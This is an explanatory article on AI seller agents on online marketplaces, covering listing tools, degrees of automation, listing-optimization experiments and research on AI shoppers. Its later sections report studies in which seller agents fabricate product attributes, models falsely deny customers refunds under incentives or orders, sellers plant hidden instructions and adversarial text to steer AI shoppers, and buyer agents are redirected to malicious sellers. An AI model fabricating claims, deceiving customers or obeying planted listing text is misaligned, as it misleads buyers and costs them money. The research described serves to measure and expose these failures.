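# AI agents as online merchants: product listings, review replies and consumer protection

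## What an AI merchant does on an online marketplace

An online marketplace is a website where many independent sellers offer goods to the public. The site's operator runs the search, takes payment and often arranges delivery. Examples include Amazon, eBay, Etsy and Alibaba's Taobao. Amazon reported in its review of 2025 that independent sellers account for more than 60% of sales in its store. Most of these sellers are small or medium-sized businesses.

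Since about 2023, marketplace sellers have been able to hand some of their work to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An AI merchant, or seller agent, is a language-model agent that acts for a seller, for example by writing product pages or answering customers. Whether buyers gain or lose from this depends a good deal on marketplace features that long predate language models.

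### One kettle, from listing to reply

Suppose a small importer wants to sell an electric kettle. The importer first creates a listing, the page or record that offers the product, with a title, description, attributes, images and price. Attributes are facts in fixed fields, such as capacity and wattage, that shoppers can filter by. The importer supplies nearly all of this information. The marketplace may ask for safety documents and scan the text for forbidden claims, but it usually doesn't test the kettle before the listing goes live.

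Next the kettle has to turn up in search. When a shopper types "fast electric kettle", the marketplace's software finds the matching listings and orders them by ranking signals, which are any facts the marketplace uses to order results: how well the text fits the query, how often earlier shoppers clicked and bought, ratings, price, delivery time and stock. Marketplaces describe these signals in general terms but don't publish the exact weights. The importer can change the text and the price within minutes, and can pay for advertising to appear higher. Sales and ratings change more slowly. Shoppers more often buy the kettles they see near the top, which helps keep those kettles there, so a small gain from better wording in the first weeks can grow into a large one. Some consumers now use an AI shopper (buyer agent), a language-model agent that compares or buys products for them, and the listing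 is a main source of information for these agents too.

When someone buys the kettle, the importer controls what goes into the box and, unless the marketplace's own warehouse ships it, how soon it leaves. Once the kettle arrives, the buyer can compare it with its description for the first time and may leave a rating and a review. The importer is supposed to influence these only through the quality of the kettle and perhaps a polite request for feedback. Ratings and reviews make up the reputation system, the public record buyers use to judge sellers they do not know, and the marketplace also uses them to rank search results.

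The last step is replying to reviews. If a buyer writes that the lid leaks, the importer can answer publicly where the marketplace allows it, or by private message where it doesn't. Later shoppers may read a public answer right below the complaint.

### Why buyers depend on descriptions and ratings

The economist George Akerlof set out the underlying problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using used cars as the example. The same reasoning applies to kettles. Say a good kettle is worth $40 to a buyer and costs the seller $30 to supply, while a bad one is worth $10 and costs $5. If half the kettles on offer are good and buyers cannot tell which, a buyer will pay at most the average value, $25. Sellers cannot supply good kettles at that price, so they withdraw them. Buyers work out that only bad kettles remain, and the price falls to $10 or less. No good kettles sell, even though each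 sale would have left the buyer and seller $10 better off between them. If a share q of the kettles is good, buyers will pay up to 10 + 30q dollars. Good kettles stay on sale only if that amount is at least $30, so at least two thirds of the kettles must be good.

A description can keep the trade from failing only if buyers have some reason to believe it. The seller of the bad kettle can type "stainless steel interior" as easily as the seller of the good one. Reputation provides part of the reason, since a seller whose kettles disappoint gets poor ratings and loses later sales, but it works with a delay and not for every attribute. A buyer can measure the capacity on the first day and will find out within a year or two whether the switch lasts. The buyer will probably never find out whether the plastic lid releases some chemical into hot water, so no review will mention it. Economists call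 attributes like this credence attributes, and false descriptions of them can last longest.

### Inputs, actions and goal

A description of a particular AI merchant has to include the information it receives, the actions it may take and its goal.

An AI merchant usually works from the seller's own product record (for the kettle: 1.7 litres, 2,200 watts, steel body, plastic lid), rivals' listings, sales figures and reviews. Seller Assistant, the agent built into Amazon's seller dashboard, draws on several of these at once. For example, if a seller asks about one product's performance, the assistant can pick up on something rivals are doing, work out whether advertising would help, consider how the listing could be better and write up its advice (Westmoreland, 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*). It also keeps a lasting memory of the seller's pricing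 patterns, inventory cycles and growth goals.

For an honest listing, it matters that the product record and the reviews are evidence about the kettle, while rivals' listings and sales figures are mostly evidence about what sells. Amazon's *Product listings with gen AI* describes a research tool, Product Opportunity Explorer, that can show a seller which features shoppers want and cannot find. In its example, shoppers for cooling beach chairs look for ventilated fabric, sun canopies and solar-powered fans. A manufacturer can use that information to design a better chair, but a person or AI writing listings could also use it to choose phrases that would sell the existing chair, even if it lacks those features.

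An AI merchant may be allowed to edit listings, change prices, buy advertising, order stock and write to customers. The seller or software vendor usually sets its goal, such as raising sales or protecting a profit margin. Because such a goal does not itself require accuracy, accuracy has to come from a further instruction, the model's training or a check by the marketplace. Researchers have run experiments on what agents claim when they compete for sales, which cannot be determined from the definition of an AI merchant alone.

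### Three degrees of automation

A drafting tool only produces text. With Amazon's listing tool, the seller types a few words, uploads an image or gives the address of an existing web page, and the tool writes a title, bullet points and a description. eBay's "Magical Listing Tool" turns a seller's photos into a title, description, category and suggested price, according to the company's *Ensuring Small Businesses Benefit from the AI Revolution*. A photo of a kettle shows its colour and shape and perhaps a brand name, but not its wattage unless the label is in view, so the seller has to supply or check any details the photo doesn't show.

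eBay drafts messages as well. Chain Store Age's *eBay streamlines selling with new suite of tools* describes an opt-in assistant, available in the United States and Britain, that suggests replies to common questions about an item or its shipping. It takes its answers from the listing and the order details, and the seller can edit or dismiss each one before anything goes out. An error in the listing can therefore reappear in the reply, where the buyer may mistake it for a second, independent confirmation.

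An agent under approval proposes a step and carries it out once a person agrees. Amazon's Seller Assistant became one in September 2025, when Amazon enabled it to plan and to act with the seller's permission. In one of Amazon's examples, a product description inadvertently suggests that the product works as a pesticide, which would make it a regulated product. The assistant alerts the seller, explains the regulatory concern and offers several ways to resolve it. If the seller approves one, the assistant makes the change. Amazon's Enhance My Listing is also an agent under approval, but it starts without a request. It continuously analyses live listings and suggests new titles, attributes and descriptions, which the seller accepts or declines with a click.

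Since September 2026, Amazon sellers have been able to use an agent other than Amazon's own. *Amazon's new plugin lets sellers manage their entire e-commerce business with AI* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that sellers can connect their accounts to Anthropic's Claude or to Amazon Quick, a workplace assistant, in about a minute. The assistant can then read their listings, stock and sales data, change prices and update listings. Sellers choose which data it can access and approve each action. The plugin began as a beta for sellers based in the United States. Mary Beth Westmoreland, the Amazon vice president who announced it, said the vision was that sellers "would never have to log into Seller Central", the dashboard they have used for this work.

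An agent that acts alone works within limits the seller set beforehand, and the seller learns of individual changes afterwards from a log, or not at all. Amazon's newest feature, "workflows" in Seller Assistant, comes close to this. Westmoreland explains that earlier versions of Seller Assistant waited for a request, whereas workflows run continuously, monitor conditions and respond even when the seller has logged out. The main examples are restocking and adjusting prices, and the feature includes an audit trail and "seller-defined guardrails".

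It is less clear how much a person still decides. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Seller Assistant gains 24/7 pricing and restocking workflows*, reports Amazon's assurance that a person approves actions before they happen, and asks who does so while the seller is asleep. The assurance holds if the workflow prepares a change overnight and waits for approval in the morning. It also holds, in a looser sense, if the seller approves a rule once ("match the cheapest rival, but never go below $32") and the software then applies it hundreds of times, though nobody reviews the individual changes. That may be tolerable for prices, which buyers see before paying, but buyers cannot see before paying that a listed product attribute is wrong.

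Independent software firms offer the same choice as a setting. On its vendor page *Run Workflow on Amazon*, Arahi AI promises that every draft waits in a review queue and that the agent acts on its own only in workflows where the seller has explicitly allowed it. In *Workflow Automation*, Jarvio advertises routines that fetch a seller's Amazon data, process it with AI on a daily or weekly schedule and send the results to email, spreadsheets or task lists. These pages are advertisements and don't establish how the software behaves, but they do show that the degree of automation can vary by task and by account. For example, a seller may let an agent reorder kettles unsupervised but review the full product description.

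Sellers can also approve the AI's work with little checking. Amazon's seller page quotes Michael Gore, co-owner of a gift company with over a thousand listings, who used the AI tools to redo the entire catalogue and said the work took hours instead of weeks. If "hours" meant one eight-hour day, he would have had under thirty seconds per listing, which is enough to notice a wrong picture but hardly enough to check a wattage against a data sheet. Another seller, quoted in Amazon's *Seller Assistant*, praises the assistant because it suggests a fix "or just handles it on its own".

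### What sellers were using in late 2026

Among AI tools for online merchants, those that draft listings have spread furthest. Amazon and eBay have both published usage figures, though each company chose what to count. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that 1.3 million sellers had used Amazon's AI listing tools by September 2025, and that the tools can generate about 70% of a listing's content. Amazon says independent sellers created more than 12 million listings with them in 2025. eBay reports totals of more than 10 million sellers and over 300 million listings, or roughly 30 per seller, with more than 500,000 new listings every day. The two companies' totals are hard to compare because eBay's is cumulative and a used item there commonly needs its own listing, while many Amazon sellers of the same new product can share one page.

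Fewer sellers use Seller Assistant, the agent that acts on an account. It had more than 230,000 monthly users in 2025, and they accepted its recommended actions more than 90% of the time. In September 2026 Westmoreland wrote of "hundreds of thousands of active users" and of capabilities that had reached over 90% of Amazon's sellers, which measures availability rather than use. Rijo points out that the user count has become vaguer over time and that Amazon does not explain how it calculated either figure. The high acceptance rate could mean that the advice is good or that sellers click "accept" without reading it.

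Shopify, whose software runs independent online shops, has offered AI-generated product descriptions and an assistant named Sidekick since 2023. Etsy and Alibaba also give their sellers AI help with listings. The usable numbers here come from Amazon and eBay.

None of those numbers measures accuracy. Fortune (2026) quotes eBay's chief executive, Jamie Iannone, as saying that the company sees 50% more listings per seller among US users of the magical listing feature. The tool may have caused the difference, or busier sellers may have adopted it sooner. Either way, more listings could contain more mistakes. Value Added Resource, a trade news site often critical of eBay, objects in *eBay Main Street Touts AI For Small Business* that the company's totals do not show whether the listings were accurate, whether the tools saved work or raised sales, or how many sellers kept using them. On the same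 site, Morton (2026) reports in *eBay Calls AI Magical Listing A Success Amid Growing Seller Complaints* that sellers complain of errors, disrupted workflows and no clear way to opt out. These complaints show that errors occur on a real marketplace, but not how often, because sellers with no trouble have little reason to write in.

The published totals have other gaps that matter just as much for consumers. They do not separate text that sellers corrected from text that was published unchanged, and they do not count changes that agents made without individual approval, or outside agents with access to seller accounts.

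### How a buyer can come to harm

Sellers could mislead people about kettles long before they had language models. An AI merchant changes how cheaply a seller can do it and across how many products, and sometimes it misleads without the seller intending or noticing it. The harm can take these forms:

- The listing states an attribute that the kettle does not have, such as a steel interior when the inside is plastic.
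- The listing leaves out a fact that would have changed the buyer's mind, for instance that the handle becomes too hot to hold.
- A reply to a question or complaint is false: it promises a refund that nobody will pay, or reports that the factory has fixed the leaking lid.
- The ratings do not reflect what customers experienced, because the seller has paid for praise or kept complaints out of sight.
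- The seller's identity is false, as when five shops that appear to compete on kettles all belong to one operator.

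## How an agent rewrites a listing to be chosen more often

An AI merchant told to raise sales will often start by rewriting its listings, because the text is the easiest thing for it to change. Some of its edits help buyers and some help only the seller, and it can be hard to tell which from the wording.

### The optimization loop

Suppose the importer's kettle is selling slowly. An agent with access to the seller's account could go through these steps:

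1. It reads the current listing next to the product record. The title opens with a brand name that few shoppers know, and the wattage appears only near the bottom of the page.
2. It reads rivals' listings and whatever it can learn about their sales. The kettles that sell best give capacity and wattage in the first few words.
3. It proposes new wording, such as "Electric Kettle, 1.7 L, 2,200 W, Steel Body", with the brand name at the end.
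4. It publishes the new version, or asks the seller to approve it first.
5. It compares sales before and after, keeps the version that did better and starts again.

On a real marketplace, the comparison in step 5 is the hard part. Suppose 1,000 people a week see the kettle and 30 buy it. Chance alone commonly moves weekly sales by five or six, so if 33 people buy the kettle after the edit, the agent has learned almost nothing. The season, the price and rivals' advertising may also have changed. An agent that keeps whichever version sold more will keep a fair number of edits that didn't help, along with any that did.

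A seller's agent can compare two versions of a listing much more easily when the shopper is also an AI. If the agent knows which language model consumers use, it can show both versions to that model a few hundred times before any customer sees either. Researchers also simulate the cycle of measuring selections and rewriting listings. In *Toolflation* (2026), for example, seller agents saw every current description and the previous round's selection counts, then chose whether to rewrite their own.

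### Writing for people, search rankings and AI shoppers

A person usually sees the photo first, then the price and the start of the title, and may never open the full description. So text written for people has to be short and make the benefit obvious ("boils two cups in 90 seconds").

A listing has to match the query before it can rank in search. If the importer leaves the capacity field empty, the kettle disappears when a shopper filters for 1.5 litres or more, even if the description clearly states the capacity. Sellers who write for the ranking also repeat the phrases that people type, which is why so many marketplace titles read like lists. But clicks and sales also affect the ranking, so the title still has to appeal to people.

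An AI shopper compares a listing's text with the consumer's instruction. It can read the twentieth bullet point as easily as the first, but it doesn't always open the product page. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University put eight language models in a simulated shop and attached an artificial cost to inspecting product details. With that cost and a vague instruction, the agents were less likely to choose the product with the lowest unit price (the price per litre or per sheet). A seller therefore benefits from putting a good unit price in the title and leaving a bad one on the detail page.

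Website owners have rewritten their pages to rank higher in search engines since the 1990s, which is called search engine optimization. Generative engine optimization is the newer practice of writing text so that AI systems select or recommend what it describes. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO* (2024), where they tested nine ways of rewriting web pages and measured how prominently each page then featured in an AI-generated answer. Adding quotations, statistics and citations worked best, increasing prominence by up to 40%, while stuffing a page with search terms did little or nothing.

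Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju applied the idea to shopping in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024). They made up a catalogue of coffee machines and used an algorithm to find a string of text that made a language model more likely to recommend one machine first when the string was added to that machine's page. The method worked for a machine that the model seldom recommended and for one that it usually ranked second. A human reader would learn nothing about coffee machines from the string. So within a year of being named, generative engine optimization included both adding evidence to a page and tricking the software that reads it.

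### How AI shoppers weigh what they see

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues measured how AI shoppers respond to each part of a product page. They built ACES, a mock online shop whose pages they could alter. In their 2025 experiments, an AI shopper saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, with titles, prices, ratings, review counts and a few tags, and had to pick one. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

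Between trials, the researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, and which products carried each tag. The "Sponsored" tag marked a paid placement, and "Overall Pick" marked the marketplace's own recommendation. Because the changes were random, hidden differences in product quality can't explain the effects of those changes.

The researchers then fitted a conditional logit, a standard economic model of choice among a fixed set of options. It gives each product a score V, which adds up the effects of position, tags, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for everything else about the product. The probability that the AI shopper picks product j is:

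P(j) = exp(V_j) / [exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + … + exp(V_8)]

If a change adds d to one product's score and the product's probability was p before, the new probability is:

p_new = p × exp(d) / [1 − p + p × exp(d)]

For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient on the rating was 4.913 per star, so a rise of 0.1 star multiplies a product's odds of being picked by exp(0.4913), or 1.634. A product that the agent picked 10% of the time would then be picked 15.4% of the time. The "Overall Pick" badge has a coefficient of 1.060, which multiplies the odds by 2.886 and would raise the same product from 10% to 24.3%.

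The table applies the formula to all three models, always starting from a product with a 10% chance of selection.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 star higher rating | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| 10% lower price | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
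| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

An extra tenth of a star increased a product's chance of being chosen far more than a 10% price cut did, which gives sellers a strong reason to tamper with ratings. The marketplace's recommendation badge had an even larger effect on Claude Sonnet 4's choices. The badge adds 1.060 to a product's score, and price enters the score as a logarithm with a coefficient of −1.623, so multiplying the price by exp(1.060 / 1.623), or 1.92, cancels the badge out. A $40 kettle could gain the badge, go up to almost $77 and sell as often as before. This estimate extrapolates somewhat, because about two thirds of the random price changes in the experiment lay between −26% and +35%, but the agent clearly gave the badge a great deal of weight.

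Position also affected the models' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position did not remove the effect. Telling them to ignore position and prioritize price made them much more sensitive to price and almost eliminated the badge's advantage. Consumers can apparently protect themselves from some of these biases by stating what they care about.

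### What a single edit achieved

A seller's agent can't give its own listing a badge, but it can rewrite the title. The ACES researchers tested how much this affects sales. For each product category, they first ran 200 trials in which only the products' positions changed, and recorded how often the AI shopper picked each of the eight products. They then chose one product at random from those picked at least once.

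GPT-4.1 acted as that product's seller agent and received a screenshot of the shop, the product's features and the market shares of all eight products. The researchers asked it for a title that would appeal more to an AI shopper, and told it not to make up features or add spurious keywords. They put the new title on the page and repeated the 200 trials with the same shuffles, so the experiment tested one round of optimization by one seller.

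On average, the edit raised the product's share by 2.69 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopper, 4.83 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.64 points with GPT-4.1. The standard errors are about 1.3 points, so the true average for Claude Sonnet 4 could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 5 points. In 75% of the combinations of category and model, the edit made no statistically significant difference. Some of the gains in the remaining quarter were very large, including 15.4 points for a brand of toilet paper with Claude Sonnet 4, 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

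Some of the edits counted in the 75% figure may have helped by too little for the experiment to detect. With 200 trials before and 200 after, a product with a 20% share has to move by about 8 points before chance is an unlikely explanation (somewhat less here, because the shuffles were the same). The experiment would therefore miss many gains of 3 or 4 points, which would still be useful to a merchant. The largest gains in any set of noisy measurements are also partly luck, so a repeat would probably find smaller ones.

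Columbia Business School's summary of the study says the edits usually just reworded or reordered features. The mousepad's original title, for example, opened with "Leather Desk Pad Protector" and ran through several more names for the same object before reaching "waterproof". The agent cut the repetition, moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" forward, specified "PU leather" (a synthetic material) and added the word "large". With GPT-4.1 as the shopper, the new title gained the 21.8 points. It gained 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the Gemini gain could easily be chance.

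The extra sales came from competing mousepads, including the one from Amazon Basics. Market shares add up to 100%, so eight sellers who each used such an agent could not all gain share. The researchers tested only what happens when one seller has an agent, and the advantage might shrink or disappear once rivals rewrite their titles too.

Buyers can lose from such an edit even if every word is true. If a kettle has a 12.5% share, the average among eight products, and a new title brings it the average gain for Claude Sonnet 4, its share rises to about 15.2%. By the logit formula, the seller could then raise the price by about 15% and still have a 12.5% share. The buyer of a $40 kettle would pay $6 more for the same product. This is a calculation from the fitted model, not an observed result.

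### Newer models and different favourites

Newer models have since superseded the three in these experiments, but the ACES group found much the same pattern when it returned to the mock shop with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Besbes and colleagues again found that a sponsored tag lowers a product's chances of being chosen, that the platform's endorsement raises them significantly, and that AI-written descriptions can bring significant gains in market share. Those models are no longer the newest either, but the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of one model because it held across two generations.

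The winning products changed more easily than the general pattern. During the 2025 study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version. The listings stayed identical, but the office lamp and toilet paper that the AI shopper chose most often both changed, and one fitness watch lost 25 points of market share. The AI shopper also went from slightly avoiding products in the top row to clearly favouring them.

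Manic (2026), in *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, reports a similar result from a more recent test. Three Claude models made 1,980 choices among 20 products sold through Shopify, and each model chose a different product most often. A product title tuned to one model may therefore do little for another, or stop working after an update. This gives sellers a reason to keep testing and rewriting their listings continuously, which is tedious for a person but easy for an agent. Plain facts that buyers ask about probably stay useful for longer than phrasing that suits one model, though ACES did not compare the two.

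ACES also leaves out much of real shopping. The AI shopper saw a single page of results, read no reviews, didn't scroll or go back and forth between products, and had no information about the person it was buying for. An agent that reads full product pages might give less weight to the title and more to the attributes. None of the gains from rewriting were measured in sales on a real marketplace.

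### Manipulative sellers and hidden instructions

The ACES seller agent was told to stick to the product's real features. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested AI shoppers against sellers without that restriction, in a simulated market built at Microsoft where language-model agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It searches, exchanges messages with several businesses, receives proposals and pays one of them. The customers and businesses were synthetic, and the businesses were Mexican restaurants and contractors rather than shops with product listings.

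Sumsub (2025), a company that sells identity checks, summarizes what happened in a market of 100 buyer agents and 300 seller agents when some sellers were malicious. Those sellers used fake reviews, appeals to authority and instructions planted in their text. GPT-4o and the open-source GPTOSS-20b redirected all their payments to the malicious sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. An AI shopper's safety evidently depended a lot on which model it used, and a consumer using a shopping app may not know which one that is.

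A seller can plant instructions in a listing that tell an AI shopper to prefer the product, often in a place or format that people don't see. This technique, which security researchers call prompt injection, has no close equivalent in selling to people. It can work because a language model receives the consumer's request and the seller's text as one sequence of words, and it can mistake a sentence in the listing for an order from the consumer. Developers can train models to treat text from web pages only as information, and marketplaces can remove text that is invisible to people, but neither measure is certain to catch every attempt.

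Bansal and colleagues found that some sellers won without any trick, simply by replying first. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as good quality. A seller agent facing such buyers would do better to answer instantly than to polish its descriptions.

Newer AI shoppers still accept bad offers. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports a November 2026 test that sent nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models bought a plainly fake deal on 37% of the trips, and Claude Opus was the only one that never did. If the trips were split evenly, at 684 per model, the other eight bought the fake deal about 42% of the time on average. These percentages are for a shop that already contains a fake deal, so the share of real purchases that go wrong this way also depends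 on how often AI shoppers come across such deals.

AI shoppers also make many mistakes on their own, so sellers' manipulation doesn't explain every bad purchase. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that they failed nearly half the time when the payments company Visa tested them on tasks such as buying a TV.

Outside the simulations, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that AI bots are accidentally steering real shoppers towards online shops that scammers created with AI. The report doesn't establish how common this is, or whether the scammers wrote their pages to attract AI shopping agents.

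### Where informing ends and exploiting begins

Instructions planted in a listing are easy to judge because they contain no information about the product. Most edits are harder. An edit can reasonably be said to inform if it adds a true fact that matters to the choice or makes such a fact easier to find. An edit that changes the choice without telling the reader anything more about the product merely exploits a bias.

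To isolate the effect of exploitation, researchers at MIT Media Lab attached nudges, short pieces of text meant to sway a choice, to otherwise identical products, so the nudges could not have helped anyone find a better one. The AI agents' choices shifted consistently, and far more than people's did.

Real products differ, so it's harder to tell what an edit contributes. One rough test is whether the seller of a worse kettle could truthfully publish the same words. The seller of a one-litre kettle can't truthfully write "1.7 L", so that edit helps a buyer who needs the capacity. But any seller could write "the smart choice for busy mornings", so if that phrase raises sales, it does so without helping buyers tell good kettles from bad ones.

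The test does not settle every case. Suppose every kettle on the page switches off when it runs dry, but only the importer's listing includes this fact. The statement is true and useful, but an AI shopper may still wrongly conclude that the other kettles lack the feature. Moving a fact to the front of the title is also ambiguous. It helps a reader who sees only the first few words, but a model that receives the whole title should not need the help, so any gain with the model comes from a quirk in how it processes text.

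Only some of the changes to the mousepad title clearly help the buyer. "PU leather" at the front is more accurate than "leather" on its own, so a buyer who wanted real leather is better off with the new version. "Large" is fair for a mousepad 23.6 inches wide but more generous for a desk pad of that size, and the old title already gave the exact dimensions. The researchers did not test the changes one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 21.8 points.

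When an AI shopper makes a purchase, the consumer may never see the phrase that decided it, and may have delegated the shopping partly to avoid such phrases. Sellers could object that slogans and packaging influence people too, and that nobody expects shops to give those up. That is fair for appeals that buyers can see and discount. Whether misleading a machine is also unlawful is a separate question.

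The optimization loop doesn't distinguish between the two sorts of edit, because either can raise sales. A seller who cares about the difference could have the agent also track returns and complaints, and reject edits that raise sales but disappoint more buyers. Returns and complaints would still miss a buyer who is satisfied with the kettle and never learns that a cheaper one on the same page was just as good.

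## How competition leads agents to make false product claims

The researchers who had a seller agent rewrite titles in the mock shop told it not to make up features. Other researchers left that instruction out, or kept it and added pressure to beat rivals, and many agents then advertised features their products did not have. Reported rates of false claims range from about 1% of sales pitches to most of the attributes that agents added to a listing. The range is wide because the experiments differed in the models they tested, what the prompts demanded and what they counted as false.

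### Mistakes, incentives and orders

Suppose the kettle's listing advertises a keep-warm function that the kettle doesn't have. The agent may have wrongly guessed that it had one, because many kettles do and the product record didn't mention it. It may have added the claim to increase sales, since the best-selling rivals all list the function. Or the importer may have ordered the false claim. Buyers see the same claim in each case, but a fuller product record would prevent only the wrong guess.

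To tell a lie from a mistake, researchers have to find out what the model knew. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 112 cases from customer service rather than listings. A written law or retailer policy determines the correct answer in each case. In a typical case, a shop owes a customer a refund to a bank card. Before scoring anything, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to, and they excluded the case if the model answered incorrectly.

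The model then talks to a simulated customer under one of three prompts. The first tells it to resolve the request accurately. The second adds an incentive by stating that card refunds count against the agent's performance record and that its objective is to avoid paying one. The third tells it to deny the refund and make up a reason. The table shows how often six of the 18 models made a false claim to a customer who was entitled to the remedy, averaged over three levels of customer trust.

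| Model | Told to be accurate | Given an incentive | Ordered to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 12.5% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.1% | 53.1% | 86.4% |

Under the accuracy prompt, no model with a published result made false claims in more than 2.1% of conversations, so innocent mistakes explain very little of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 53%. The mistake rate is low partly because the researchers had already removed the cases that a model misunderstood. On the neutral question, the weakest model misjudged about 11% of the cases where the customer was entitled to something. Agents that write listings from incomplete records may well guess more often than that.

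Across all 18 models, the incentive alone led to false claims in about a quarter of conversations, and the order led to them in about 69%. Newer models did not reliably make fewer false claims. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash made false claims in 36–39% of conversations under the incentive, compared with 9–16% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The incentive prompt was strong. In the refund cases, it told the agent to avoid a cash refund "by any means available", which is close to an order to lie. If an importer only asked for more sales, the agent would presumably lie less often than these figures indicate.

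It can also be hard to tell whether a single model is mistaken or lying. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) studied workplace agents that had to justify a choice whose real reason was confidential. Many gave false or misleading reasons without being told to, and in their written reasoning they often acknowledged evidence against a claim but still concluded that the claim was not false.

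### Scoring a listing claim by claim

The experiments on listings define false claims in different ways. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, count fabrications, which are attributes the agent added that the product does not have. *Toolflation* counts unsupported claims, which the evidence shown to the seller agent contradicts, and overclaimed features, which the product mostly fails to deliver when tested. It treats a feature missing from the evidence as contradicted.

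In this invented example, the record for the importer's kettle lists a capacity of 1.7 litres, a power of 2,200 watts, a steel body, a plastic lid, a switch that turns the kettle off when it runs dry, and one factory test in which a litre boiled in 2 minutes 55 seconds. The agent receives the record without the entry for the switch. Someone also tests 30 kettles from the warehouse, and only 12 boil a litre in under three minutes. The agent then publishes the claims below.

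| Claim in the listing | Shown to the agent? | True of the kettle? | Fabrication | Unsupported | Overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 litres | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2,200 watts | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Boils a litre in under 3 minutes | Yes, from one test | For 12 of 30 kettles | No | No | Yes |
| Switches off when dry | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Keep-warm function | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
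| Steel lid | No, the record gives plastic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Perfect for busy mornings" | – | Too vague to test | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

Yang and colleagues' fabrication rate is the share of false claims among those the agent added to the attributes it received. Here the agent added three claims (the dry-boil switch, the keep-warm function and the steel lid), and two are false, so the rate is 67%. Those two make up only 33% of the listing's six testable claims.

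The listing has three unsupported claims and three overclaimed features, but the two sets differ. The agent mentioned the dry-boil switch without grounds, though the claim was true. It had grounds for the boiling time, but most buyers will wait longer than the listing states. Unsupported claims therefore measure the agent's honesty, while overclaimed features measure how accurate the listing is for buyers.

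### Merchants working from real brand catalogues

Yang and colleagues built their simulated market from 793,678 products in the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each product's record lists its materials, certifications, options and key features. The researchers put some of these attributes in the starting listing and withheld the rest. The AI merchant could leave the missing attributes out, fill them in truthfully or invent them. It also saw rivals' listings and a list of the attribute fields it was allowed to use.

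The honesty instruction told the agent to include an attribute only if the product had it. The researchers then added one of two texts about competition. One made beating competitors on attractiveness the agent's only objective. The other warned that the agent would lose the sale if it left out any attribute that a top competitor listed, and it ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers." Despite the honesty instruction, 63–80% of the attributes that the agents added were fabricated, depending on the model and the competition text.

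Perhaps the instruction was badly phrased, so the researchers tried six versions:

- the original instruction;
- a polite request;
- a strict rule that forbids inventing attributes;
- an appeal to the merchant's integrity;
- a checklist that has the agent verify each attribute before adding it;
- a warning that false attributes lead to complaints, a lower reputation and a penalty.

With the text about beating competitors, fabrication rates across models and versions were 43–93% when the prompt had an honesty instruction and 82–99% when it didn't. With the text about missing attributes, the rates were 52–83% and 65–88%. The instructions usually reduced fabrication, but most of the added attributes were still false.

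Only the warning about consequences made a large difference, and only for two of the models. When the text about beating competitors was present, the warning brought GPT-4.1 mini down to 48% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 43%, while Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 72% and Gemma 3 27B at 81%. The warning appealed to the merchant's own interest rather than to honesty. No penalty followed in this test, though the researchers built one for a separate experiment.

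All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so we can't infer from the rates how often a merchant using a late-2026 model would fabricate claims. The rates may be somewhat too high even for the old models, because a brand's catalogue record can omit a feature that the product has, and an agent's correct guess about that feature would count as a fabrication.

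Competition also affected fabrication, which was negligible when a merchant had a distinctive product but rose sharply when many merchants sold nearly the same thing. This makes sense, because a merchant whose product has the same attributes as everyone else's can stand out only by claiming more. Plain electric kettles are one such crowded category.

AI shoppers also preferred false listings. The researchers showed them two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. Llama 3.3 70B chose the false listing almost every time, and GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at least 95% of the time. Gemma 3 27B chose it 80% of the time when it contained one invented feature and 90–99% of the time when it contained several.

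The prompt asked those shoppers for the best value based on the listed attributes and the price, and they had no way to check the attributes. A person in the same position would probably prefer the longer list too. The test shows how strong the incentive to fabricate is when nobody can verify a claim. A shopper that could read reviews might choose differently.

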